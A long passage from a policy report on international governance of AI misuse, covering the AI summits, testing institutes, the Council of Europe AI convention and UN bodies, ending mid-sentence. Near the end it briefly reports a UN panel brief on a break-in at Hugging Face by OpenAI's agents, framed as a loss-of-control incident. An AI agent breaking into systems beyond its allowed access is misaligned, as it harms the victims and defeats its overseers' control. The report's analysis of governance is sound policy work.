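Wide support was easier to get on these terms. The declaration had 88 endorsers on 21 February, and Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon brought the total to 91. The ministry's list now has 92 entries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom.

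The American signature makes sense given the conditions Washington had reportedly set in Paris, since the New Delhi declaration omits existential risk and the United Nations and treats the environment mainly as a matter of energy efficiency. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the declaration is no clearer about global governance than the Paris Statement was and never mentions national security. MP-IDSA had suggested that Britain might have refused to sign in Paris partly to avoid antagonising the United States, and Britain's decision to sign in 2026 once Washington did fits that guess. Perhaps British officials also saw no point in refusing a text that required so little.

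Singh hoped that frontier developers would agree to share data with governments on how people use their models. Just before the summit he called this a "work in progress", and the declaration records no promise by any company. Usage data could in principle help a government spot patterns of misuse, but Singh wanted it to plan how to retrain workers. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

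### Did the focus narrow?

Observers disagree about whether the summits' focus narrowed or widened, mainly because they are measuring different things. The focus widened in the number of subjects covered. The British summit was about the safety of frontier AI, while leaders in Seoul gave innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety. The Paris summit had five streams, and the New Delhi summit had seven "chakras".

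Attendance grew as well. The British government had capped it at 100 people from about 30 countries, while more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries went to Paris. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives 600,000 recorded participants for New Delhi, but this figure is not comparable with the others because the Indian summit was the first open to people without an invitation.

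Alanoca and Okolo nevertheless write that the official summits are narrowing their focus. In their view, innovation and national AI champions have crowded out governance, safety and social questions, and companies have more say than civil society. In New Delhi, the organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. The summit's dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

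The summits' agenda on dangerous capabilities shrank in Paris and New Delhi. "Risk" and "safety" became less prominent in the declarations, and "frontier", which the leaders in Seoul still used, does not appear in either text. Safety had once been the whole programme, but it was only part of one of five streams in Paris and one of seven working groups in New Delhi. New Delhi was a slight improvement on Paris because the working group had an official place.

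In Paris and New Delhi, the summit series lost the work that might have led to a limit on misuse by users, above all the work on risk thresholds. The earlier summits had not set such a limit. The declarations also became somewhat weaker on surveillance. The first three all refer to human rights, but the New Delhi declaration does not, though it calls for respect for "national sovereignty".

### Why the summits changed

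*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI leaders talk, argues that technological, commercial and political forces together caused the turn from safety to action. This is plausible but leaves open which force mattered most, a question that the order of events helps to answer.

The summits' focus began to change before the new administration took office in Washington, although that is the most popular explanation for the shift. The Seoul Declaration was issued on 21 May 2024, more than five months before Donald Trump won the American presidential election, and it already mentions "the upcoming AI Action Summit to be held in France". Joe Biden's government had also signed that text, with its three equal goals of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Trump's return explains much of what followed, including Vance's speech and the American refusal. It probably also influenced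 the New Delhi text, which reads as though its drafters wanted the United States to sign.

The hosts' interests explain the agendas better. Each host chooses the name and themes of its summit, and France and India both had commercial aims. Macron used the Paris summit to attract investors, telling them that France's nuclear power stations could supply the electricity that AI needs. Singh openly said that selling India's AI services was a goal. Self-interest played a part at Bletchley too, since Britain had expertise in testing models and announced a permanent institute for that work at the summit.

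Commercial rivalry explains much of this shift, because it made investment more valuable to a host country than a statement about AI's dangers. CEPA describes Paris as a contest over who could pay for computing power and get AI into industry. Rivalry also puts any country that keeps a promise to slow down at a disadvantage, and Anthropic gave this as its main reason for abandoning its own promise.

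Poorer countries' demand for AI played a smaller part in Paris, although India co-chaired that summit and its prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued there for fair access to AI. By New Delhi it mattered a great deal. According to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while estimates for much of Africa, Asia and Latin America are below 10%. Governments in those regions had good reason to care more about getting AI than about restraining models they neither build nor control. Their demand is difficult to separate from India's own interests, because India gained influence by speaking for them.

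### The case for a wider agenda

There is a better case for the wider agenda in Paris and New Delhi than critics tend to allow when they call it a distraction. Frontier AI affects people everywhere, but the summits began as a meeting of governments that mostly already had some power over it. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, an AI policy group, told Transformer that AI safety had historically done a poor job of including the Global South and called this a flaw. The wider forum also produced some safety work, as researchers used the New Delhi summit to launch a Global South network on AI safety.

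Misuse is another reason to include many countries. In the criminal case, the hospital, the gang and the company could be in three different countries, and only the company's country is likely to have a frontier AI industry. A group of AI-producing states could agree on how to test models, but it would leave out many of the police forces needed to find the gang. The New Delhi declaration had enough endorsers to be useful here, but it contains nothing about investigations, warnings to victims or help between police forces.

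Another defence of the summits is that they keep governments in contact. An expert in international governance told Transformer that if something bad happens in 2029 and everyone wants to act, governments will be grateful to have a summit series already. After Paris, however, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits. The series seems worth keeping, provided that someone uses it to prepare, because governments that avoid discussing dangerous AI there for several years will have few plans ready when they need them.

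The strongest objection to the wider agenda is that other bodies already cover it. The UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), among others, work on access and social effects, whereas the Bletchley summit had filled a gap. Lucia Velasco, a researcher at the Oxford Martin School, also asked why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far behind it. She and her co-authors proposed two tracks, one on the safety of advanced AI for a core group of leading countries and companies, and one on the public interest for a broader group. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), written before the Paris summit, likewise recommends keeping advanced AI as the only theme or as a core track.

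Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks steering the summits back towards Bletchley's aims would be a mistake. He argued in RUSI that safety and security need their own process, because mixing them with diversity, inclusion and economic growth would weaken the work on each. He also expected Washington to accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more readily, since it would not require society-wide regulation. He would start with criminals and other non-state attackers. The United States, China and Britain have far more computer systems to defend than any gang, so all three gain if powerful models are hard for criminals to hijack.

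His proposal suits the criminal case well, but it suits the surveillance and weapons cases much less, because there the user is a state and might be taking part in the talks. The two-track plan shares this weakness, although it keeps the countries that might be victims more involved in the discussion.

### The safety institutes drop "safety"

The summits' most lasting practical result may be a group of government bodies that test AI models. At Bletchley, the British government announced that its temporary Frontier AI Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, and AI companies agreed to give government agencies early access to their models. In Seoul, leaders annexed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) to their declaration. Governments then set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November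 2024.

The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy signed it but are not separate members. China is not a member, although by the time of the Paris summit it had created an AI safety association with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai.

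Several institutions then dropped the word "safety" from their names. Days after the Paris summit, the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). Britain became its coordinator at the same time. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

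Work on misuse has continued under the new names. CAISSI worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average and 67% at best. The models answered most of the questions that they had themselves flagged as potentially dangerous. These are Scale's own results, and the laboratory trial with novices showed that a correct written answer is some way from a working weapon. Still, governments can use such a test to find out what a model would tell a would-be poisoner.

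The network's joint work is now largely about how to test AI models. Members compare methods and look for agreement on what makes an evaluation reliable, as the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explained before the New Delhi summit. The network issued its first guidance on best practice when it met in Seoul in July 2026. Britain and America seem to cooperate most closely on testing the models themselves. RUSI reported in early 2025 that the two countries were working together to test frontier models before release.

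Common methods are useful because a company cannot easily dismiss a result that ten governments know how to reproduce. In the enforcement test, however, they help with only a small part of detection. An evaluation can show that a model would help a gang attack a hospital, but not that a gang is using it that way. The network also has no authority to stop the gang or the company.

The International AI Safety Report also continued after the summits' focus changed. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit, with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and organisations. Britain's AI minister wrote in the foreword that the summit would showcase the report, but the summit's declaration, issued less than three weeks after the report, does not mention it.

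### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its president, Guy Parmelin, made the offer in New Delhi, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would follow as host in 2028. (The Bridgetown summit of November 2026 and the Paris Call lie outside this series.)

The Swiss government has chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. It expects to spend about 6 million Swiss francs and has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans. Sponsors may contribute but must not gain undue influence, which partly answers the complaint about corporate power in New Delhi. The summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, an annual ITU conference.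 Alanoca and Okolo complain that technology companies supplied almost half of AI for Good's speakers in 2025.

NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Switzerland's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity for everyone and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". This wording brings back both "safe" and "use". In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking in Geneva on behalf of about 40 countries, said that governments must recognise the threat of arbitrary surveillance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland also wants to stress the participation of developing countries and make AI governance "operational". Switzerland has not announced plans to revive the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds.

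## What does the Council of Europe's AI convention require?

Unlike the summit declarations, the Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it can create legal duties. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The treaty's full title is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe Treaty Series No. 225). It is not yet in force, because only the EU has ratified it.

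The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) uses the word "misuse" once, in the preamble. The signatories are "concerned by the misuse of artificial intelligence systems" and oppose the use of AI for repression, including unlawful surveillance and censorship. A preamble sets out aims but creates no duties of its own. The articles impose duties on governments, and none of them directly forbids a person or company to do anything with a model.

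Article 1 requires each party, meaning the EU or a state that has ratified the treaty, to "adopt or maintain" measures that put it into effect. The measures should be stricter where harm is more severe or more likely. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has, and measures can include guidance with no legal force. The drafters wanted to apply existing human rights to AI, not create new ones. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is a good guide to what the drafters meant.

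### Public bodies and private companies

Article 3(1) treats governments and companies differently. Each party must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private firms acting for them, so a police force cannot avoid the treaty's obligations by hiring a contractor. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires the party to "address risks and impacts", but lets it choose how. It can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

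"Other appropriate measures" could require very little of a government. The drafters accept that a government may not need new legislation and that voluntary measures can count, so it could rely partly on company promises like those made in Seoul. But it could not do nothing, because the duty to address the risks is binding.

Three signatories have declared how they will deal with private actors, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it has not described. The EU will use its AI Act of 2024 to apply the principles and obligations to private actors that sell, supply or use AI systems in its territory. Companies in the EU therefore have firm legal duties, but those duties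 come from a law that the EU passed before it ratified the treaty. A company in Ukraine might face only a voluntary code.

### Security, defence and research

Under Article 3(2), a party does not have to apply the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. A security service that used a model to read everyone's messages could therefore still violate the European Convention on Human Rights, but it would not have the AI treaty's additional duties, such as documenting the system so that people can challenge its use.

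The drafters tried to keep this exemption narrow, explaining that it applies "only if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. The treaty still covers regular police work, and it covers systems with both civil and security uses when they serve a civil purpose. But police work is exempt once national security is at stake, and the treaty assigns no outside body to check a government's claim that it is.

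The defence exemption in Article 3(4) is simpler and wider, excluding "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty without conditions. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work, so there was probably little room to negotiate. They add that other international law still applies to military AI.

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a system is available, the drafters expect its design and development to comply with the convention too. The exclusion covers only research on AI systems, so it would not apply to a biologist who uses a finished model to study a virus.

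### Remedies, risk management and bans

Suppose a police force uses an AI model to identify possible extremists, and it wrongly flags a woman. Under Article 14, her government must ensure that the police document any system that could significantly affect human rights and give the information to authorised bodies. Where appropriate, she should also receive enough of this information to contest the decision. She must be able to complain to a competent authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, which the drafters say should include human oversight when an AI system makes or substantially informs a decision affecting someone's rights.

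Under the convention, a government owes people a remedy only "to the extent" that its other international obligations require one, and it decides for itself whether a system's effect on human rights is significant. The drafters also allow exceptions to transparency for public order and security. They recognise that people may never learn that an AI system has harmed them, which is a particular problem when surveillance is secret.

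Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before release. The measures must take account of a system's "context and intended use", which fits misuse poorly because criminals rarely use a system for the purpose its developer intended. But parties must also consider "actual and potential impacts", which a willing government could easily read to include foreseeable misuse.

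Article 16(4) is the closest the convention comes to a prohibition. Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters confirm that each party decides which uses are incompatible and whether a ban is the right response. A government that sees nothing wrong with using AI to monitor its critics can therefore decide not to ban it.

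### Who checks compliance?

The countries that join the convention do most of the checking themselves. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A government can set up a new body or give the work to an existing one, such as a data protection authority. The drafters want these bodies to be functionally independent of the people they oversee, but accept that some may be part of government departments.

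Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. It can discuss problems, recommend interpretations of the convention and hold public hearings, but its recommendations are not legally binding. The Council of Europe's secretary general calls a meeting when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks for one.

Under Article 24, each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The report covers what the party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1). It does not have to cover activities the party has exempted on national security grounds. The conference has no inspectors and no power to demand documents.

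Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate or use "any other peaceful means of their choice". The treaty doesn't allow one party to take another to an international court without its consent, and it gives individuals no international complaint procedure. The conference can restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles, and similar measures are possible against non-members. The treaty contains no fines or trade penalties, and a party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

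### How the compromises came about

A committee of government representatives spent two years drafting the treaty. According to the Council of Europe, its 46 member states took part along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended as observers. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the discussions.

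The negotiators disagreed most about whether the treaty should cover companies. By June 2023, the news site Euractiv was reporting an American-led push to exclude them, in an article reposted as *From EU's AI ambitions at risk*. According to National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the European Commission wanted the treaty to cover the public and private sectors by default, while the Americans wanted it to cover companies only if their own government opted to include them.

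The talks stalled in January 2024. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, as the law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The American, Canadian and Japanese delegations had no vote, according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*, but a treaty without their countries would have had much less reach. Article 3(1)(b) is a compromise that gives every party a duty concerning private companies, as the Commission wanted, without requiring any party to impose the treaty's own obligations on those companies.

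It is less clear which governments wanted the security exemption. Shortly before the final negotiating session in March 2024, ECNL, a non-profit that works on civil society law, wrote in *Open letter CoE AI Convention negotiators* that the negotiators planned an exemption similar to the one in the EU AI Act. If so, the EU was in a weak position to object, whatever it thought about companies. ECNL also complained of a "free pass" for companies and "security hardliners".

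More than 90 civil society groups, along with prominent academics, asked in AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) for the treaty to cover the public and private sectors equally and to include no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. The negotiators granted neither request, although the security exemption does have its human rights condition.

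Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's secretary general, called the convention "a strong and balanced text", Irish Tech News reported. The Council's parliamentary assembly regretted that it treated public and private actors unequally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Karine Caunes of CAIDP, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, was disappointed by its treatment of companies and concerned about the exemptions, but thought the treaty would be a milestone. ECNL found significant flaws in the treaty, in *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), published by the digital rights network EDRi.

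Some of the criticism goes slightly too far. Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to do something about private companies, so it is not a true opt-in, though Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, argued that the treaty's "opt-in nature" meant it was not especially binding, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. Article 3(2) covers "national security interests", but Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls it a "blanket exemption" and misquotes the phrase as the broader "national interests".

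The critics are right that both clauses leave much to each government's discretion. The security exemption is the more serious weakness because it removes the treaty's duties altogether, while the private-sector clause only lets governments choose a weak way of meeting them.

The compromise on companies won the signatures of all five countries that had threatened to stay out of the treaty, but none of them has ratified it.

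### Is the treaty in force?

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June, according to a Council of Europe notice. In October 2026 the Dutch database still showed 21 signatories and one ratification.

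| Group | Signatories | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe member states | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
| Other states | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| International organisations | European Union | European Union |

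Four more signatories therefore have to ratify, including at least three Council of Europe member states. Even if all four ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before 1 April 2027. Until it takes effect, it does not bind anyone, including the EU.

Some websites wrongly claim that the treaty took effect on 1 November 2025. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the site of the auditing company BABL AI, makes this claim and lists the United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified. None of the four had, and France has not signed in its own name. Overheid.nl's dated log of changes shows no ratification before the EU's. Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, a legal journal article marking the treaty's first anniversary in September 2025, also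 reported only signatures and described the five ratifications as a condition still to be met.

Ratification usually takes time because a government has to check its own laws first. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister praised the treaty's flexibility, but an analysis was still needed before ratification, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

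The United States signed the treaty on the opening day, under President Biden. It has not withdrawn its signature, but it has not ratified the treaty or declared how it would deal with private companies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* described Senate ratification of any major new human rights treaty as hard to imagine. The Trump administration's dislike of multilateral AI rules, which was clear at the Paris summit, makes ratification even less likely.

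China did not negotiate or sign the treaty. So even if the treaty enters into force soon, it will probably not bind the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. GPPi concluded that the treaty's value would depend on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

### The three test cases

If the treaty were in force and every country involved had ratified it, none of the exemptions would apply to the criminal case, where a gang uses a company's model to break into hospitals abroad. The attack threatens patients' rights, so the company's home country would have a duty to address the risk. Norway would have to apply the risk-management principles to the company, which might then have to monitor its service for this kind of misuse. A company based in Ukraine might have much less to do.

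The treaty itself would not, in either country, require the company to close the gang's account or warn the hospitals. Article 25 requires governments to cooperate and to exchange useful information about AI's effects "as appropriate", but it sets up no procedure for obtaining a suspect's records, so the police would need another treaty to get them.

The surveillance case should suit this treaty best. A government that reads its citizens' messages to find its opponents is doing what the preamble condemns, and its agencies are public authorities under Article 3(1)(a). Article 11 would require them to protect privacy, and Article 5 would require measures against using AI to undermine democratic institutions. But the government could describe its opponents as a threat to national security. AlgorithmWatch warned during the negotiations that face recognition, AI border controls and the scanning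 of social media profiles could all be labelled as national security.

The human rights condition would still apply. The drafters explain that security measures which interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the country's human rights treaties require it, must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Mass surveillance of peaceful critics would almost certainly fail that test. But someone would have to discover the programme and bring it before a body willing to rule against the government. Another country could object, but Article 29 would only entitle it to insist on talks. The government could also leave the treaty.

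The treaty barely covers the weapons case. If a military laboratory runs a model to help develop a biological weapon, the defence exemption applies. A government that gave the work to a civilian agency could claim the national security exemption. If the laboratory also trained its own model, the research exemption might cover that work until the model was put into use.

A biological weapons programme would still breach the separate treaty banning such weapons, so it would fail the condition in Article 3(2) that security activities comply with international law. But the AI treaty provides no way to act on that breach. It gives nobody the right to enter the programme's laboratories, and the government would not have to mention the programme in its reports.

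### What national courts and oversight bodies could do

The treaty would be most useful in a country whose courts are already independent. A journalist there might suspect that the police have used a model to search her messages. She may already have a right to privacy, but she has to prove that the search happened. If the police were conducting an ordinary criminal investigation, the treaty would require them to document the system because it affects her rights so seriously. An authorised body could then see the records even if she could not, and she would have somewhere to complain.

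If the police claimed that national security was at stake, a court could ask whether the claim was true. The convention's exemption covers only activities that relate to national security, and the drafters' explanation gives judges a reason to read it narrowly. Judges' powers would depend on national law. In some countries they can apply a treaty directly, while in others, such as the United Kingdom, parliament must first turn it into domestic law. Many of the convention's articles are also too general to support a specific court order. Judges would probably use them more often to interpret existing privacy and data protection laws than to strike down a surveillance programme.

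A well-funded oversight body could do more, because it would not have to wait for a victim to find out. It could check whether police forces keep proper records of the models they use, and whether companies follow the measures the government has chosen for them. The treaty does not specify the body's powers, so a government could appoint a weak one. Other parties could raise that at the Conference of the Parties, and campaigners could use the country's own reports to argue that it was not meeting Article 26.

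The treaty could also become stricter. Its preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and the drafters expected that separate protocols could make major changes. A protocol could ban particular uses of AI or give the Conference of the Parties power to investigate, if enough governments accepted it.

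## What can the United Nations do about misuse?

The United Nations (UN) Security Council can order all 193 UN member states to act, including the United States and China, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention will bind only the governments that ratify it. So far the Security Council has debated AI but has not used this power to limit how people use it. The UN's other work on AI misuse consists of expert advice and discussion, which create no duties for anyone who builds or uses a model.

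### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an agency

In October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the United Nations, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended seven measures: an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network to build expertise in countries that lack it, a global fund, a common framework for AI data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

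None of these would stop a user from misusing AI. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation, and forums and funds are a reasonable answer to at least the first two. Its members discussed an international AI agency but chose not to propose one. They thought governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, but evidently believed that point had not arrived in 2024. A bolder proposal might also have divided them, since the body presented its report as a majority consensus that no member had to endorse in full.

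Their condition looks closer to being met now that Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, the lower of the company's two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons.

### A scientific panel and a dialogue

Governments took up the first two recommendations within days. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology. In it, governments decided to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. They took another eleven months to agree on the terms, set out in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025).

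The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research and writes one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell governments how to respond. The resolution gives the panel no power to investigate an incident or demand a company's records.

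The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. Participants discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned", and two co-chairs then write a summary. The agenda includes safe and secure AI, human rights and human oversight, but the resolution that set up the Dialogue does not mention misuse.

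Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI. An early draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) described the Compact as covering the non-military domain. By June 2025 the draft excluded military AI from the resolution itself, and in July negotiators extended the exclusion to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The UN General Assembly discusses military AI separately, for instance in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, and talks on autonomous weapons have their own forum. But if a military laboratory used a model to develop a biological weapon, that would be outside the remit of the panel, the UN's main scientific body on AI.

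The Assembly adopted the Compact and resolution 79/325 without a vote. The United States made its opposition formal in February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote and strongly objected to the panel's creation. The Assembly approved the members, two of whom are American, by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

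### What the panel says about misuse

In its preliminary report, released on 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) is firmest about cyberattacks. It says that criminals have already used AI to assist attacks and that the models have improved quickly. In tests in early 2026, a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer remotely with two malformed packets of data. After the makers of the Firefox browser began using advanced models to look for security bugs, they fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

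Those are successes for defenders, but an attacker can use the same skill to find a way in. A hospital that runs old software and installs updates slowly is poorly placed to fix a flaw before an attacker exploits it.

The panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors, although it says studies show that AI is lowering the expertise such an attacker needs. This fits the mixed evidence from the trial with laboratory novices and Anthropic's own tests. The panel also finds that AI has made it possible for governments and businesses to monitor whole populations, which it calls a formidable challenge to the right to privacy.

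The panel judges that the developer of a closed model has the greatest ability to limit misuse, but that even this ability is "currently insufficient". The developer of an open-weight model has almost no such ability, because it can't monitor the model's use or withdraw the model. Models are also more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data, and a filter designed to catch English-language fraud may miss a scam that uses East African mobile money.

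Outsiders can do little to check any of this. Developers design most of the tests and decide what to show governments, so the panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. It also points out that companies have no common standard for analysing how people use their models while protecting privacy, although this usage information would help most with detecting misuse.

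These findings are cautious. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that the members had written the report in about a month and a half and that it contained the minimum they all agreed on, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the briefing. A journalist then asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought this restraint made the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

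Their defence is sensible, given how Washington voted. It also has a drawback, because the people best placed to say which safeguard would work are not allowed to say that governments should require it. The panel already pushes against this limit. It calls a UN platform for talks among developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and says companies need legal incentives to build safer systems.

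### The thematic briefs

The panel has since published two briefs, neither mainly about misuse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first on 21 September. The brief examines the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it treats as evidence about loss of control. Its most useful suggestion for misuse is that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders. Collective security is the Security Council's field, and the Council met on AI two days after the announcement.

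Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel turned a failure of corporate oversight into a technical mystery and neglected ordinary liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. This is somewhat unfair, as the panel's announcement gives neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident. But their point about liability is good, and it applies at least as well to misuse. A company that may have to compensate a hospital has a reason to watch for gangs among its customers, whatever its model's goals are.

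The second brief, from 22 November, is about how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. One way is to adapt open-weight models to local needs, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. The panel also wants effective guardrails for frontier models before and during deployment. The two aims can conflict, since the panel found in July that developers cannot control an open-weight model after release. A small model for crop forecasts poses little danger, but the conflict will grow as open-weight models become more capable.

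### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the programme had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, unequal access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The panel presented its report, and Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

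Red lines, meaning uses or behaviours that governments would ban outright, come closest to a rule on misuse. But the secretary-general cannot impose them, and IISD's account of the week mentions no commitment by any government to adopt one. A commitment was unlikely because the resolution provides for a summary by the co-chairs and does not ask the governments present to negotiate or sign anything.

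The Dialogue's strength is its broad membership. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Foreign gangs will attack hospitals in some of those countries or operate from them, so their police and legislators need to be involved eventually.

The next session, in New York in May 2027, should have somewhat more information to draw on. The panel's first full annual report is due to inform it, according to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Under resolution 79/325, the session's co-chairs must also consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether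 the panel and the Dialogue continue. The common understandings would not be law, but governments could use them as a first draft of a law.

### How the Security Council can bind every state

The General Assembly can mostly only recommend things to governments. The Security Council can give them orders. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, the treaty that every member accepts on joining, states agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII, and it uses them in two steps:

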